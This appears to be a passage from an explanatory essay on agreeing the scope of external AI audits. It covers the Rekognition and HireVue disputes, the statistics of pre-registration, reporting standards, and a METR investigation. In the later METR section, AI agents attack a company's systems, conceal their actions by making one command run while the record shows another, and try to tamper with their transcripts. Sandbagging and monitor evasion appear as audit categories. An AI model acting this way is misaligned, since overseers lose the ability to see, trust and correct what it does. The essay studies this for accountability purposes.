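# Agreeing the Scope of External AI Audits in Advance

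## What an audit covers and how its findings come to be called selective

In an external audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, outsiders examine the developer's models or practices. Developers often call this a third-party evaluation or assessment. Some auditors work under a contract with the developer, who pays them and decides what they can see. Others, mostly academics and journalists, test a product without the company's consent, using access that any customer can buy. The word "audit" has no settled meaning. Alex Engler, who compared early audits of hiring software in Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, listed some of the choices it leaves open. An auditor may examine one model or a random sample of many, run its own statistics or accept the company's, and publish everything or give the results only to the client.

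### The parts of a scope

The scope of an audit is what it covers. An auditor has to pick the behaviours to look for, such as whether a chatbot lies or a hiring tool scores men and women differently. The auditor also picks risk domains, the areas of harm where those behaviours matter, such as discrimination or cyberattacks. Finally, the auditor picks which model to test and which version of it, since developers update models often and customers may go on using old versions for months.

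System settings are easier to overlook. For a test, a developer can turn safeguards on or off, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, and can give the model tools such as a web browser or withhold them. The testers' prompts, the written instructions they give the model, also matter. Access determines whether the auditor sees only the model's answers or also its code, its training data and the company's internal records. Finally, the period covers the dates of testing and, if the auditor is checking a company's practices, the months of records it examines.

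Changing any one of these can reverse a conclusion. In an invented example, an auditor sends a chatbot 200 requests for help breaking into a company's network, with the developer's safeguards off. The model gives usable help 60 times, and the auditor reports that it assists attackers in 30% of attempts. Had the safeguards been on, with the same model, requests and dates, usable help would have got through only twice, and the rate would have been 1%.

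Both figures are correct. The 30% is roughly what an attacker could get by stealing the model or bypassing the filter, and the 1% is what a customer typing the same requests would get today. If the auditor publishes only the 30%, the developer will object that the tested system is not for sale, while publishing only the 1% will lead critics to ask who decided to leave the safeguards on.

A selectivity dispute is a disagreement over whether an audit's findings reflect a biased choice of what to test or report. The developer complains that the auditor picked damaging tests, while the public complains that the developer steered the auditor towards safe ones. Steering means using access, contract terms or advice to keep an auditor away from likely weaknesses. To judge the developer's complaint, an outsider needs to know what the auditor had already seen when it chose its tests. Judging the public's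 complaint requires knowing what the developer offered, discouraged or refused.

### Amazon and the charge of picking damaging tests

In January 2019, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini published an audit of commercial software that classifies faces in photographs as male or female. The audit followed up Gender Shades, a 2018 study in which Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found high error rates on darker-skinned women in products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. It repeated the test on those three companies' products and added Amazon's and those of a smaller firm, Kairos. Raji and Buolamwini tested Amazon's product, Rekognition, in August 2018. It made no errors on lighter-skinned men but misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women.

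A day after the paper's publication, Matt Wood, who ran AI at Amazon's cloud business, responded in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He called the paper misleading, mainly because it tested the wrong function. Rekognition's "facial analysis" feature assigns attributes such as gender or a smile, while its "facial recognition" feature matches one face against others. Wood wrote that the two use different technology and training data, so errors in analysis are not a reliable guide to errors in recognition. He also objected that the researchers had used a version that predated significant improvements Amazon made in November, and that they had not stated their confidence threshold, the level of certainty below which a user discards the software's answer.

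The objection about function had some force, because the test measured gender classification. Raji and Buolamwini had added Amazon to their list after learning that it was promoting facial recognition to police forces, and Wood could quote their stated aim of exposing weaknesses in "commercial facial recognition products". *Note to Press* (2019), from the Washington think tank ITIF, took Amazon's side on both function and version. It said the study hardly mentioned recognition, and it blamed The New York Times, not the study, for making recognition the story.

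Buolamwini argued that the distinction between facial analysis and facial recognition protects Amazon less than the company wanted. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), she told a committee of the US House of Representatives that recognition is one of a family of facial analysis tasks, and that lawmakers should examine the whole family. A group of researchers that included the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio agreed. They wrote that bias in one system "is cause for concern in the other", according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019). Their argument makes bias in recognition more likely and gives a reason to test for it, but doesn't show that it exists. Later in 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested face matching in 189 algorithms and found false matches 10 to 100 times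 more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. This supports the researchers' concern about the industry but doesn't show whether Rekognition's own matching is biased.

Both sides had a point about the version. Buolamwini replied that customers sometimes keep using older versions, and asked how many had moved to the new one, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. But Amazon does seem to have fixed much of the problem. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) tested Rekognition again in October 2019, on photographs of 80 celebrities. Its accuracy at classifying gender differed by only 0.5 percentage points between the groups it handled best and worst. (The photographs were different, so the comparison with 2018 is loose.) In the same test,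 the gap was 29.1 points when the software had to estimate age to within eight years. An auditor that month would therefore have reported near parity or a serious failure, depending on whether they tested only gender or only age. The researchers suspected that companies fix the tasks they have been publicly tested on and leave the others alone.

The threshold complaint deserves more attention than it got. In its own rerun of the Gender Shades test, IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% on darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM had counted only answers in which the software was at least 99% confident, so the choice of threshold can greatly change the measured error rate. Wood said that police should use a 99% threshold too. Yet Biometric Update also relayed a statement from a sheriff's office in Oregon that used Rekognition: "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence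 threshold." An auditor could defend testing the software either as Amazon recommended or as this customer used it.

Wood countered with tests that Amazon had chosen and run itself, including one on 12,000 images that showed no significant difference in gender classification across six ethnic groups. Buolamwini answered that Amazon had disclosed too little about the images for anyone to judge the result.

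Raji and Buolamwini tested Amazon's Rekognition using the function, photographs and scoring method from Gender Shades, which had been published six months earlier. They could hardly have chosen any of these after seeing Amazon's results in order to do damage. Amazon mostly disputed whether this was the right thing to measure, and an auditor can face that complaint even after settling every detail in advance.

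### HireVue and the charge of steering

HireVue sells software that scores job applicants on recorded video interviews and games. In 2019 a privacy group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, filed a complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission accusing HireVue of "unfair and deceptive trade practices" (Fortune, *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, 2021). HireVue denied breaking the law. In the spring of 2020 a small consultancy, O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), audited the software at HireVue's request. ORCAA's founder, Cathy O'Neil, had written a well-known book against careless use of algorithms.

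"This was not a comprehensive audit," ORCAA's auditors wrote of their work for HireVue in *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020). They examined one use of the product, ready-made assessments for early-career candidates, and left out the custom assessments, which HireVue builds around outcomes that a client specifies, such as sales or length of service. They reviewed documents and interviewed HireVue's staff, a client, an AI fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. They relied on HireVue's own account of whether it had carried out the fixes it promised. They also warned that the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business.

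In its January 2021 announcement, HireVue (2021) called the audited assessment "a representative use case" and quoted the auditors as concluding that "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The original sentence begins "The assessments" and refers to the ready-made assessments for early-career candidates, so substituting "[HireVue]" extends the conclusion to the whole product line.

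Critics attacked both the audit's scope and HireVue's publicity about it. In his Brookings paper, Engler called the audit highly limited, said that HireVue had misrepresented it, and complained that readers had to accept a nondisclosure agreement to see the report. He slightly overstated ORCAA's caveat, writing that ORCAA had said the audit was not representative, when it had written "not necessarily". In *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), by the technology news site The Markup, Liz O'Sullivan, whose company sells software for monitoring algorithms, praised ORCAA's analysis as thoughtful and blamed HireVue for turning it into marketing.

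HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told The Markup that the company had been open to any type of audit, including one of its whole process, and that ORCAA had asked to concentrate on a single use case. She said HireVue had not limited the auditors' access in any way, had released the report, and had named the specific scenario in its announcement. In an interview for VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*, the chief executive, Kevin Parker, also denied mischaracterising the results. O'Neil told The Markup that she could not comment.

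None of this shows that HireVue steered anyone. ORCAA wrote that it had encouraged the company to choose a "challenging" case, one that would raise hard questions about fairness, and such advice works against steering. But the two accounts don't quite match. ORCAA's wording suggests that HireVue made the choice and that the aim was difficulty, while Zuloaga said that the two had worked together to find a case that overlapped with what most candidates go through. Looking for a hard case is different from looking for a typical one, and an outsider can't tell which aim decided the choice. The complaint about the announcement is much better supported, because anyone can compare the two texts.

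People still suspect steering because of how these arrangements work. *Outsider Oversight*, a 2022 paper, points to "clear precedent" for auditors being compromised because the audited company selected, paid or employed them. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded an auditing firm, told The Markup that she had turned down audits when companies demanded to review the results before release. Engler's counterexample was an audit of Pymetrics, another hiring-software company, by researchers at Northeastern University. They examined seven models, some drawn at random from recent clients, did not tell the company what the examination would involve, and kept the right to publish.

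### Pre-registration

Medicine and psychology had a version of this problem well before AI did. A researcher who measures many things and reports only the striking results can mislead without writing a false sentence. If a team checks a drug that does nothing against 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

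Pre-registration is the usual remedy. Before they know any results, researchers write down their question, what they will measure and how they will analyse it, and file the plan in a registry that dates it and keeps the original text. When they publish, they explain any departures from the plan and separate the analyses they planned from the ones they thought of later. The unplanned analyses are sometimes the most interesting part, but readers know to treat them as leads that need a fresh test. A separate body of research examines how much pre-registration reduces selective reporting in practice.

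A registered scope applies the same procedure to an audit. It is a dated record, made before testing starts, of the behaviours, models, domains, settings, access and period. In the invented case above, the auditor might register 200 requests, a named version of the model, runs with safeguards both on and off, and a rate of usable help above 5% as cause for alarm. If the testers then notice that the model also lies about what it has done, they report that as an unplanned finding. If the developer withdraws the named version halfway through and the testers switch to its successor, they disclose the change as a deviation. Miranda Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a study for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) in Washington, recommends that auditors disclose which version they examined and decide before the test what results would be worrying.

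If the scope had been registered in advance, Amazon could still have said that gender classification was the wrong function to test. But if it had seen the plan, it could have said so in August 2018, before there was a result to explain away, and everyone would have known which version the finding described. The gain looks larger for HireVue. A public record of which use case the parties picked, who suggested it and why would have made it risky to use the word "representative" in a press release.

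### Breadth and independence

Audits differ too much for one rule about scope to suit them all. Bogen's study classifies them by breadth of inquiry and by independence. From broadest to narrowest, an audit can be exploratory, with no fixed list of harms; structured, within a set list; focused, on a single harm; or specific, measuring against a defined benchmark. Bogen considers an audit more independent when the company under examination has less control over the audit and over how others hear of the results.

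In a talk, *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, she classified two familiar kinds of audit by breadth and independence. Red teaming, in which a company's own staff attack a model before release to see what goes wrong, is broad but has low independence. New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent audits that measure one bias metric in automated hiring tools. These audits are specific and have medium to high independence. They are good for comparing employers but poor at finding forms of discrimination that the metric doesn't capture.

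By her definitions, Raji and Buolamwini's test of Rekognition belongs near the specific, highly independent corner, because they tested one function on one set of photographs and had no contract with Amazon. ORCAA's work gathered a broader range of concerns but covered only one use of the product, and it was moderately independent at best, since HireVue was the client. The embedded assessments that began in 2026, in which outside staff work inside a developer's offices and systems, can be as broad as the parties like, but their independence depends on the terms.

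Every choice of auditor and scope involves a tradeoff. Outsiders with no tie to the company have the most freedom to publish, but Bogen noted that they may lack the technical access to verify much, or even to check that the data a company gives them is accurate. An open-ended inquiry can catch harms that nobody had listed, but it also gives whoever runs it "tremendous latitude", in the words of Bogen's study, to avoid topics that would reflect badly on their own products. Such an inquiry is also hard to plan in advance because its purpose is to find surprises, whereas a plan for a single benchmark is easy to register.

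People disagree about who should set an audit's scope and how firmly it should be fixed. Some want the auditor and the developer to publish a dated scope before testing starts, so that neither can quietly change it once results come in. Others would let investigators pursue any problem they find evidence of, because a plan can list only the problems that somebody has already thought of. There is also a case for letting the developer set limits, because it has to protect security, trade secrets and users' data and knows its own system best. Some would leave the decision to law or professional standards, much as financial auditors follow rules that their clients did not write.

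## The case for publishing the scope before testing starts

Anyone who reads that a model failed a safety test needs to know how many tests the auditor ran, because a single failure in sixty tests may be luck. Registering the scope puts the number of planned tests on record before anyone knows the results, so readers can later compare how many tests the auditor planned, ran and reported. This is the best argument for registration because it helps with both complaints about selective testing. A developer will find it harder to claim that the auditor kept testing until the model failed, and the public can see which planned tests are missing from the report.

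### Sixty tests and one alarm

A hypothetical audit covers four models from one developer: its flagship, a small cheap model, last year's flagship, which some customers still use, and a model that is not yet on sale. The auditor picks three risk domains: cyberattacks, biological weapons and financial fraud. In each domain, it looks for five behaviours: helping with a harmful request, lying about its own actions, exceeding its permissions, evading monitoring, and deliberately doing badly on a test. Four models, three domains and five behaviours make 60 combinations, or cells, and each cell is a separate test.

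The auditor runs the model 200 times in every cell and counts the bad answers. Some bad answers are inevitable, if only because graders make mistakes. Suppose the auditor treats a true rate of 2% as acceptable. A model at that rate gives four bad answers in 200 runs on average, but by chance it gives eight or more about 5% of the time. If the auditor raises an alarm at eight or more, each cell has a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

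Across 60 cells, those small risks add up. If every model is acceptable in every cell and the tests are independent, the chance of no false alarms is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so the chance of at least one is about 95%. On average, the auditor should expect three false alarms (60 × 0.05).

Suppose the audit's only alarm is that the small model lied about its actions in the fraud tests. Seen alone, this is decent evidence of a problem, because an acceptable model would set off that alarm only one time in twenty. But a reader who knows about the other 59 cells will notice that one alarm is fewer than chance alone would usually produce. The auditor should still repeat the test, since a real problem in that cell would look the same, but nobody should withdraw a product over it yet. Seven alarms would be much harder to dismiss, because 60 acceptable cells produce seven or more only about 3% of the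 time.

The total number of planned cells matters just as much when the results are good. Suppose the published report covers 45 cells and all of them are clean. Without a registration, this looks like a complete pass. A registration listing all 60 planned cells would let readers ask about the other 15, and they may notice that these are exactly the cells for the model not yet on sale. Readers usually can't do this at the moment. In *PREP-Eval*, a proposed protocol for planning and pre-registering AI evaluations, Carro, Burnell and colleagues looked at recent system cards, the documents in which large developers describe a new model and its tests. They found very little on why the developers had picked the benchmarks (standard test sets) they reported, or on whether the model had taken others that went unreported.

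The 95% figure assumes that the tests are independent, which is rarely true in practice. Models from one developer share training data, and an automated grader that misreads one model's answers will probably misread the others' too. In the extreme case, where all four models always give the same result, the 60 cells amount to 15 independent tests, and the chance of at least one false alarm falls to about 54%. The average number of false alarms is still three, but they occur in groups of four.

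An auditor who wants fewer false alarms can require stronger evidence in each cell. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 60 tests, the threshold becomes 0.05/60, or about 0.0008 (one in 1,200). This keeps the chance of any false alarm across the audit to at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. In the invented audit, it raises the number of bad answers needed to flag a cell from eight in 200 to twelve.

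The stricter threshold misses more real problems. A model whose true rate of misbehavior is 5%, two and a half times the acceptable rate, will give at least eight bad answers in 200 runs about 79% of the time, but at least twelve only about 30% of the time. If six of the 60 cells had a problem of that size, a threshold of eight would catch about five of them and add two or three false alarms. A threshold of twelve would catch about two and add almost none. With roughly 500 runs per cell instead of 200, the stricter test would catch such a problem about three times in four, but the whole audit would grow from 12,000 runs to 30,000.

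For dangerous behaviours, missing four problems seems worse than raising three false alarms. It seems better to keep the lower threshold as a screen and repeat any alarming cell with 200 fresh runs. An acceptable model fails both rounds in any given cell about one time in 400, so the chance of at least one false alarm surviving across the whole audit is about 14%. The auditor still catches about 62% of the real problems. But the auditor has to register the repeat rule too, or critics can suspect that somebody repeated the embarrassing cells until the results improved.

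Readers will disagree about which of these corrections to use, but they can apply whichever they prefer as long as the figure of 60 is public. No statistical method will recover an unpublished figure from the published results.

A fixed denominator gives developers a new way to cheat, by padding the scope. If a developer persuades the auditor to add 540 trivial cells, one alarm in 600 looks negligible, and the Bonferroni correction requires even more bad answers to raise an alarm. Medical researchers deal with this by naming a primary outcome before a trial begins. The auditor could also name five primary cells, such as the cyberattack tests on the unreleased model, and judge them separately. The correction for those cells is then 0.05/5, so an alarm takes ten bad answers instead of twelve, and the chance of catching the 5% problem rises from 30% to about 55%.

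### What the registration has to record

The registration needs at least nine fields, because if it listed only "deception" and "the current model", the auditor and the developer could each reinterpret both terms once the results came in.

| Field | Entry in the invented audit |
|---|---|
| Model identifiers | Exact version names of the four models, the company hosting each, and what happens if the developer replaces one |
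| Behaviours, with pass and fail criteria | Definitions of the five behaviours with sample answers; eight or more bad answers in 200 runs is an alarm |
| Risk domains | Cyberattacks, biological weapons and financial fraud, with the kinds of task in each |
| Settings and access | Safeguards on; web browser available; no access to the model's code |
| Effort and stopping rule | 200 runs per cell; one repeat of 200 after any alarm; testing ends on 30 June |
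| Exclusions, with reasons | No image inputs (budget); no languages except English (no qualified graders) |
| Unplanned discoveries | Separate heading in the report; fresh test before any firm claim; same-day warning to the developer if users are at risk |
| Publication rights | Auditor publishes within 60 days; developer can request redactions for security only, and the report marks each one |
| Disputes | A named outside statistician rules within ten days; the report prints both sides' arguments |

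A version name alone doesn't identify a model. In 2026, government institutes from nine countries and the EU published guidance for third-party evaluators, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*. It recommends also recording who serves the model, because two hosting companies can run the same model with materially different capabilities. For instance, one may have compressed it to save money or may allow only shorter inputs. The institutes also want evaluators to record whether safeguards were on and justify that choice.

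Evaluators often leave out pass and fail criteria. In *PRML*, a 2026 fundraising page for a tool that timestamps evaluation criteria, the tool's maker reports reading all 29 published case studies from a Singaporean programme for testing AI products. The programme asks participants in writing to publish their pass thresholds, but the maker found that a reader could work out the rule for passing in only three case studies, and only one gave an explicit number. The maker is raising money for a tool that would fix this, so the finding calls for some caution, but anyone can repeat the count from the published case studies.

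The stopping rule keeps auditors from extending a test until chance produces a finding. An auditor who finds nothing in 200 runs and then runs 200 more has a second chance of a false alarm. Checking the accumulated data twice, with a 5% false-alarm rate each time, raises the overall rate to about 8%, and further checks raise it more. A clean result also means little unless readers know how hard the auditor tried, because a model that misbehaves 5% of the time will get through 20 runs without a bad answer about 36% of the time.

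Exclusions need reasons because a reader who sees only a gap can't tell a tight budget from a hidden weakness.

The last three fields cover events that nobody can schedule. If the testers find something outside the 60 cells, such as a model that leaks other customers' data, they follow the rule in the table. If the developer and the auditor disagree about whether a finding is in scope, somebody has to decide, and it is much easier to agree on that person early than after a bad result.

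### From the first draft to the final report

PREP-Eval, a proposal to pre-register AI evaluations, covers much of this. It has six phases (goals, design, plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions), with registration at the end of the third and a completed report at the end of the sixth. But it is a general protocol for evaluators, and Carro and colleagues intended it mainly for small and medium-sized teams. There doesn't seem to be a published proposal for a public registry of frontier AI audits that includes the developer's objections beside the auditor's plan. The case for one has to draw on their protocol, the institutes' guidance, research on what audit reports omit, and complaints from companies and critics about past audits.

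The auditor first drafts the scope. The French national institute for AI evaluation advises evaluators to begin by settling which decision the work will inform and which results would change it, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In the invented audit, the decision is whether the unreleased model should go on sale, so the cyberattack cells are the primary ones. The auditor then picks test methods and gives a reason for each. Carro and colleagues warn against picking a benchmark because it is popular, which is the usual justification in system cards.

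The auditor then sends the developer the draft and sets a deadline for a response, perhaps two weeks. The developer might object that last year's flagship retires in May, that no fraud customer gets a web browser, and that it can't let outsiders run biology tests on the unreleased model. The auditor accepts the first point and moves those tests earlier, but rejects the second because customers can connect a browser themselves. The auditor can't overrule the third, so the five biology cells for that model stay in the grid, marked "refused" with the developer's reason. This is a scope limitation, a restriction that stops an auditor from gathering evidence needed for a conclusion. If the auditor deleted those cells, the grid would shrink to 55 cells and the audit would look complete.

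Once the scope is public, the developer can't credibly claim to have just found a flaw in a test after the results are published. Publishing the scope also constrains the auditor, because anyone can see which good objections they ignored.

The auditor then deposits the agreed plan with a third party. Academic researchers often use the Open Science Framework, a public repository. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers evaluate AI models, registered its protocol and its criteria for including papers there, and later listed its departures from the protocol in a separate section. Another method takes less work and uses a hash, a short code that a program computes from a file and that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. With *PRML*, a tool built on this idea, an evaluator fills in nine fields, the tool hashes them, and an independent authority timestamps the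 hash. Afterwards anyone holding the original file can check that it hasn't changed. This proves that the criteria existed before the timestamp, but not that the tests were run after it. *PRML* lists tying the record to the run as the main technical gap still to close.

Some of the plan has to stay private. Nobody should publish working prompts about nerve agents, and a model that trains on published questions will score higher than its abilities justify. In the AISI post, the Canadian institute argues for openness about an evaluation's purpose and methods, with "selective disclosure" of hazardous datasets and of techniques for defeating safeguards. Registration is compatible with this approach, because the auditor can publish the 60 cells and the pass marks and deposit the prompts privately with the third party. A sealed plan keeps more private, since the developer can't see it until testing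 ends.

An auditor with access to a public product could still cheat by running the tests first and then registering the cells that failed as the plan. Carro and colleagues call this "post-registration" and think public registration discourages it, because reviewers may ask for changes that the auditor can't make to work already done. The developer's two weeks serve the same purpose here. The auditor should also declare any pilot runs, which the developer can check against its usage logs.

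Evaluators usually have to adjust their prompts to find out what a model can do. But an auditor who tries ten prompts in a cell and reports only the worst result hides the number of attempts. Ten tries at a 5% false-alarm rate give a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggest a good remedy, which is to hold back some test questions for the final score. As a starting point, they suggest using 70% to 80% of the questions to adjust prompts and settings and holding back the other 20% to 30%. Evaluators shouldn't look at the held-back questions while they are still adjusting. They should also log every version they tried, with the reason for each change and its effect.

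Even with a published scope, something will go wrong. If the developer replaces the small model halfway through its 15 cells, the auditor's log of the deviation should give the date, the reason, the cells it affects, and whether anyone had already seen results from them. The last item matters most, because switching models is harmless before anyone has seen results but not afterwards. Carro and colleagues consider deviations "completely acceptable" if the evaluators can explain them. The maker of PRML also had to log a deviation. The project's page had set 1 December 2026 as the date for judging whether the project had worked. When the date moved to February 2027 and the test changed, the maker posted a dated correction and remarked that a project about fixing criteria in advance shouldn't edit its own silently.

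Finally, the report accounts for all 60 cells. In the invented audit, the auditor ran 52 and reported them all, the developer refused five, and time ran out on three. One cell produced an alarming result, the small model lying in the fraud tests, but this did not recur when the auditor repeated the tests. The testers also found the data leak, which they report separately as unplanned. A sceptic can still argue that these were the wrong 60 cells, or that the developer's reason for refusing five was weak, but everyone can now see both the list of cells and the reason.

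### What current standards ask auditors to disclose

Most of this information is missing from published reports. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, proposed a standard summary to accompany an evaluation, much as a nutrition label accompanies food. They drew it from 25 earlier papers and from interviews with ten experts. An audit card covers six kinds of context:

- who the auditors are, including their expertise and background
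- what they evaluated: the scope, the goal, and the changes that would make the findings out of date
- how they evaluated it
- what access, computing power, time and money they had
- the integrity of the process, meaning how somebody chose the auditors, who paid them and under what terms
- who reviewed the work, and how outsiders can send corrections

For each, the auditor should also justify the choices and state the assumptions and limitations behind them.

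Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 reports on frontier models, from 2023 to early 2025, on how fully each covered these points, from 0 (no coverage) to 2 (thorough coverage). The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators tested and 1.15 on how they tested it, but only 0.35 on access and resources and 0.15 on integrity. Only seven of the 20 described the evaluators' access or resources. Three mentioned selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and those mostly discussed the people hired to provide human comparison scores, not the auditors. None gave conditions under which the findings would expire.

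Many of the 20 reports were by developers on their own models, but seven came from outside evaluators (Apollo Research, METR and the British and American government institutes). All seven scored zero on integrity. The researchers scored disclosure, not the quality of the work, so these may have been excellent evaluations, but a reader who suspected steering could not have checked. Practice may well have improved since early 2025.

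The rules at the time gave evaluators little reason to disclose more. Of 21 laws, voluntary standards and company policies that the researchers examined, eight called for reporting on the integrity of the process and two on the auditor's access. The interviews suggest that evaluators also disclose little because outside access to the most advanced models is voluntary, and an evaluator who demands a paragraph about contract terms may be refused. Several experts also wanted guidance on timeframes before an evaluation starts, because the rush to release a product often shortens testing. A registered end date would at least put the shortened schedule on record.

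Audit cards and registrations overlap a great deal, but an evaluator normally fills in a card after the results are known. An auditor who ran 60 tests and liked the results of only 45 could therefore fill in a card for an audit of 45 tests, and every line on it would be accurate. Carro and colleagues make this criticism of a similar template, Eval Factsheets, which they say can "wash questionable practices a posteriori". The easy fix is to fill in most of the card before testing and the rest afterwards.

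The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of third-party evaluators that the nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs, has focused on evaluators' independence. In December 2025 it issued AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, which Transluce's *Governance* page calls a standard and checklist. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor and includes a check on their employment. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argued that this is far too weak. He wrote that the check overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard does not expressly bar control by a competitor. He also argued that AEF-1 can't deal with an evaluator who goes easy on a company in the hope of being invited back.

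Scopes should be registered, in addition to checking for conflicts of interest, because an evaluator who wants more work can soften an audit by quietly dropping awkward tests. A public list of 60 cells lets readers see which tests are missing. It does less against an evaluator who runs every test but describes the results too kindly.

The AI Evaluator Forum has since asked for more in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter of September 2026. More than 100 signatories called on frontier companies to embed independent evaluators who would keep full editorial control, take no payment that depends on the findings, and be open about their methods, their access and the broader terms of the evaluation. Evaluators who must disclose these details anyway could publish them before testing with little extra work, and the details would be much harder to rewrite afterwards.

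The clearest official endorsement of pre-registration comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which calls it best practice for AI evaluations in the glossary of its guidance. The Network defines it as writing, reviewing and approving both the experiments and draft reports of the results before starting to set up the model for testing. In the main text, it also wants evaluators to define what they are measuring "precisely and in advance" and to acknowledge what they leave out. However, the guidance covers only automated tests of what a model can do, not red teaming, tests of AI agents, or propensity tests, which measure how a model tends to behave. Most of the 60 cells in the invented audit are propensity tests, so the auditor would have to apply the principle without detailed instructions.

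Registration is still very rare. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), another reporting scheme, has a field for a pre-registration and, according to *PRML*, found it filled in for 0.0% of 635 benchmarks. (A benchmark is a set of questions, not an audit, so the figure is only a rough guide to what auditors do.) PRML's maker runs a small public registry and admits that adoption is close to zero. Carro and colleagues say that their protocol will need a repository of registrations, but leave open who should run it. A body like the clearinghouse proposed in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), which would accredit and fund evaluators, could do so.

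An assurance firm told PRML's maker that its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing, which suggests that auditors may not need a public registry. The maker called this the best objection so far. A private plan keeps the auditor and the client honest with each other, but readers outside the contract have to take both the plan and its date on trust, and they are the ones asking questions in a dispute over selectivity.

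Registration takes work, and Staufer and colleagues worry that even fuller reporting would burden small organisations. Carro and colleagues reply that planning early mostly means doing the same work sooner, and that it can save an expensive round of testing that could not have answered the question. That's plausible, but their paper doesn't establish it. Five of their six worked examples apply the protocol to studies that other people had already designed, and the sixth is hypothetical, so none shows what happens when a developer disputes the plan. They also say the protocol is poorly suited to evaluations with very short deadlines, routine tests with settled methods, and purely exploratory work.

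## The case for letting investigators follow the evidence

A registered list of 60 tests helps readers only if whoever wrote it knew which tests to include. Some investigators doubt that anyone knows this for the newest AI systems. They would rather give outsiders broad access, let them investigate whatever looks wrong, and rely on published evidence to keep them honest.

### Evidence before verification

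Ajeya Cotra made this argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026), after a run of incidents in which AI agents had attacked real companies' systems during tests. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, but she was writing for herself. She thought it was too early to have outside groups verify developers' safety commitments, which many people wanted, because she considered companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and training may have only taught models to do well on the tests that companies report.

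If a developer states that it monitors its agents appropriately, an auditor could register fifty tests of that claim and still not know which results would make it false. Cotra would instead have investigators produce new evidence. They might plant some bad behaviour, see which instances the monitors miss, form a hypothesis about why, and use it to choose the next experiment.

Cotra had already tried working from a fixed list when she wrote *Total research transparency would be nice* in July 2026. In it she described how METR prepared its Frontier Risk Report, for which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta answered questions. METR had to work out its argument about risk beforehand and ask only questions obviously linked to it. This left no room "to discover unknown unknowns", and METR couldn't make open requests such as "describe your training process in detail". A friend of Cotra's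 compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

The companies' demand for justification caused much of this trouble, and a registry need not make the same demand. But a developer that comments on a draft scope can ask why each item is there, and the items that nobody yet understands are the hardest to defend. Cotra's argument also supports a more basic objection to fixed tests, which is that a test needs a pass mark, and it's hard to set a sensible one for a risk that nobody can measure. The best questions often come from the first week's evidence, which the auditor doesn't have when writing the list.

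### Publishing the evidence instead of a plan

An investigator without a list is open to both complaints about selectivity. Cotra's answer is "evidence transparency", publishing as much of the evidence behind a conclusion as possible. She expects this to help rival companies learn from one another and to bring in scientists who gain less from rapid progress. Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator wasn't lying, but they could check its judgment, and a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator.

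Buck Shlegeris's *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* distinguishes reports that state the facts they rely on from reports that amount to "based on private facts, things look ok". A reader who suspects bias can do very little with the second kind.

Cotra's own example is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which she worked on. It concerns the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI. After they pointed out gaps in the data in their draft reports, OpenAI twice invited them back. They spent six days there in total and substantially revised their findings. For example, they first took "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages for a phase of a project, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

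The investigators agreed a scope beforehand, but it consisted of seven questions rather than a list of tests. One question was whether the agents had actively concealed what they did. While pursuing that question, the investigators found a technique that hardly anyone could have put on a list of tests in advance, in which one command runs while the record shows another. They found it in about 7% of some 1,300 transcripts.

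But their freedom had a drawback. METR estimated that at least 20% of the agents had shown clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and counted some other kinds of tampering, came to about 50%. An auditor who chooses between such definitions after seeing the results can more than double the headline figure. METR disclosed both figures and the reason for the gap, so readers can take the difference into account. Registering a definition in advance would have removed the choice, but METR would have had to guess at a suitable one before anyone had read the transcripts.

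Publishing evidence works less well for searches that find nothing, because readers may never hear about them. Investigators could address this by publishing a log of every search, including the failures. METR published an account of its methods but, as Cotra acknowledges, not its prompts or code. Developers can also redact the evidence itself from a report.

### Failures that nobody listed

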